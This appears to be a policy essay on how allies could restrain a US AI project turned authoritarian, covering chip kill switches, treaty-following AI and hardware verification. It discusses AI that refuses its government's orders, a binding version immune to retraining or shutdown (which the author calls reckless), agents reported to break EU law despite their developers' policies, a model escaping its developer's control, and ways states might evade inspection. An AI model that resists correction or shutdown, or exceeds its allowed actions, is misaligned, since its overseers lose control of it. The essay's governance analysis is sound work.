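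Forethought doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggested a milder version in which each founding member would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. A member would do so if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

This almost solves the problem of a junior partner misusing its switch, since the partner could destroy only its own property. Americans should also find it much easier to accept. But it is a weak restraint on the United States. If the allies owned half of the project's chips and destroyed them all, they would have none left, while the United States would still have the other half. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the loss would set the United States back by about nine months.

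The allies would therefore have little reason to destroy chips in their own countries, which they could use to defend themselves. The switch makes more sense for chips they own in the United States and are about to lose anyway. The French navy sank its fleet at Toulon in 1942 for a similar reason, to keep it from the Germans. The allies would have to act before American engineers disabled the switches, so they would face the same problem of ambiguous warning signs. The switches would also have no effect on chips the United States owns outright, including any it buys later.

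### AI that refuses to attack allies

The other measures try to take AI away from a government that has turned authoritarian. Developers could instead build AI that wouldn't help such a government attack its allies. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that AI agents used by governments should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. *Treaty-Following AI* extends this to agreements between states. An agent would obey its government unless an order broke a specified treaty.

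Suppose an American official told such an agent to plan a cyberattack on the Dutch power grid. The agent would look for parts of the treaty that the plan might break and consider what they meant. If the wording was unclear, it could consult rulings by a court or panel that the treaty had set up. It would then estimate how likely the plan was to violate the treaty, and refuse if the risk was above an agreed limit.

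The treaty could ban both attacks on members' sovereignty and assistance with coups, so treaty-following AI might protect citizens as well as allies. It could also make promises easier to believe. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that countries will struggle to trust a state's pre-AGI commitments about what it will do after AGI if the state's own AI would help it break them. Human officials can refuse to take part in an attack on an ally, and treaty-following AI would partly preserve that check.

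AI systems have become good at legal work but are less reliable at following rules. In the 2025 Jessup competition, an international contest for law students, judges gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis weak. *Treaty-Following AI* also cites experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but didn't use that method to reach their answers. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* found that agents mostly carried out tasks that broke EU law, even where their own developers' policies seemed to forbid it.

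Better training might fix this. A harder problem is that a government could show inspectors a model that obeyed the treaty and use another for its attacks. If the treaty covered only military agents, the government could give the work to an agent in a civilian department. To prevent this, the partners would have to know which model was running in every important system. Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to stop an army from swapping the restricted chip in a drone for an ordinary one when a war began.

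Davidson says that under a truly binding version, the United States would have to be unable to attack its allies even if it tried to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it, pass new laws or bomb its data centres. American voters would have to give AI permanent military and political power over their government, which Davidson thinks might seem insane to them. Inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could defeat the AI, which Davidson compares to predicting "who would win this civil war". They couldn't establish this by examining how developers had trained the model.

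Such a transfer of power would also be reckless while nobody can be sure that an AI has the aims its developers intended. A weaker version, in which most military AI would refuse to attack allies, is much more sensible. It would at least delay a president who ordered an attack. Davidson expects governments to hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which people couldn't take it back. He wants allies to start now by asking to see the instructions that govern AI in the US government and arguing that military AI should obey international law.

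### How ready the technology is

Few of these controls are ready to use against a determined state. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI, check claims about it or enforce rules. The ones most needed for treaties are among the least developed.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready now | They miss chips that owners keep for themselves |
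| Measuring electricity use | Ready for finding large data centres | It can't by itself tell AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| Software that recognises AI training | Up to 95% accurate when operators cooperate | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate evasion |
| Counting and limiting computation on the chip | Needs years of research | It has no working prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such limits, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they started in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which is later than many forecasts for AGI.

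Ansari argues that hardware should aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. International nuclear inspections work in a similar way. This is a realistic goal for a treaty between states that want to avoid being caught, but it is much less useful against a government that has openly surrounded a data centre with troops, because the partners would know about the violation and still have to find a way to stop it.

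Other researchers are more hopeful about verification than about physical control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though they would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that all sides had checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Those inspections would need the host's permission, so partners should expect to lose them early in an authoritarian turn, although the expulsion of inspectors would be a clear warning. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that basic tools for testing another country's models securely should be available soon, but that existing chips may not withstand attacks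 by well-resourced states.

Researchers are working on some of the missing parts. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia chip. Such measurements could help inspectors check whether an operator who claims only to be running a model is training one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The device could help reveal that someone had sent out secret results, but it wouldn't directly stop anyone from producing them. In August, IFP, an American think tank, was still calling for prototypes, shared test equipment and a first fully verifiable data centre.

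American lawmakers mostly want controls that they would hold themselves. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to this year's defence bill, would require ways to check where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could do this, while the industry's trade group had publicly called the requirements "potentially infeasible". The version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them. It would help Washington notice a junior partner diverting chips to China, but it wouldn't let any partner check on chips in the United States.

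According to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026), another bill would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. This could be valuable if a model escaped its developer's control. But if the US government turned authoritarian, the president's appointees would control this power and could use it against a company that refused to help.
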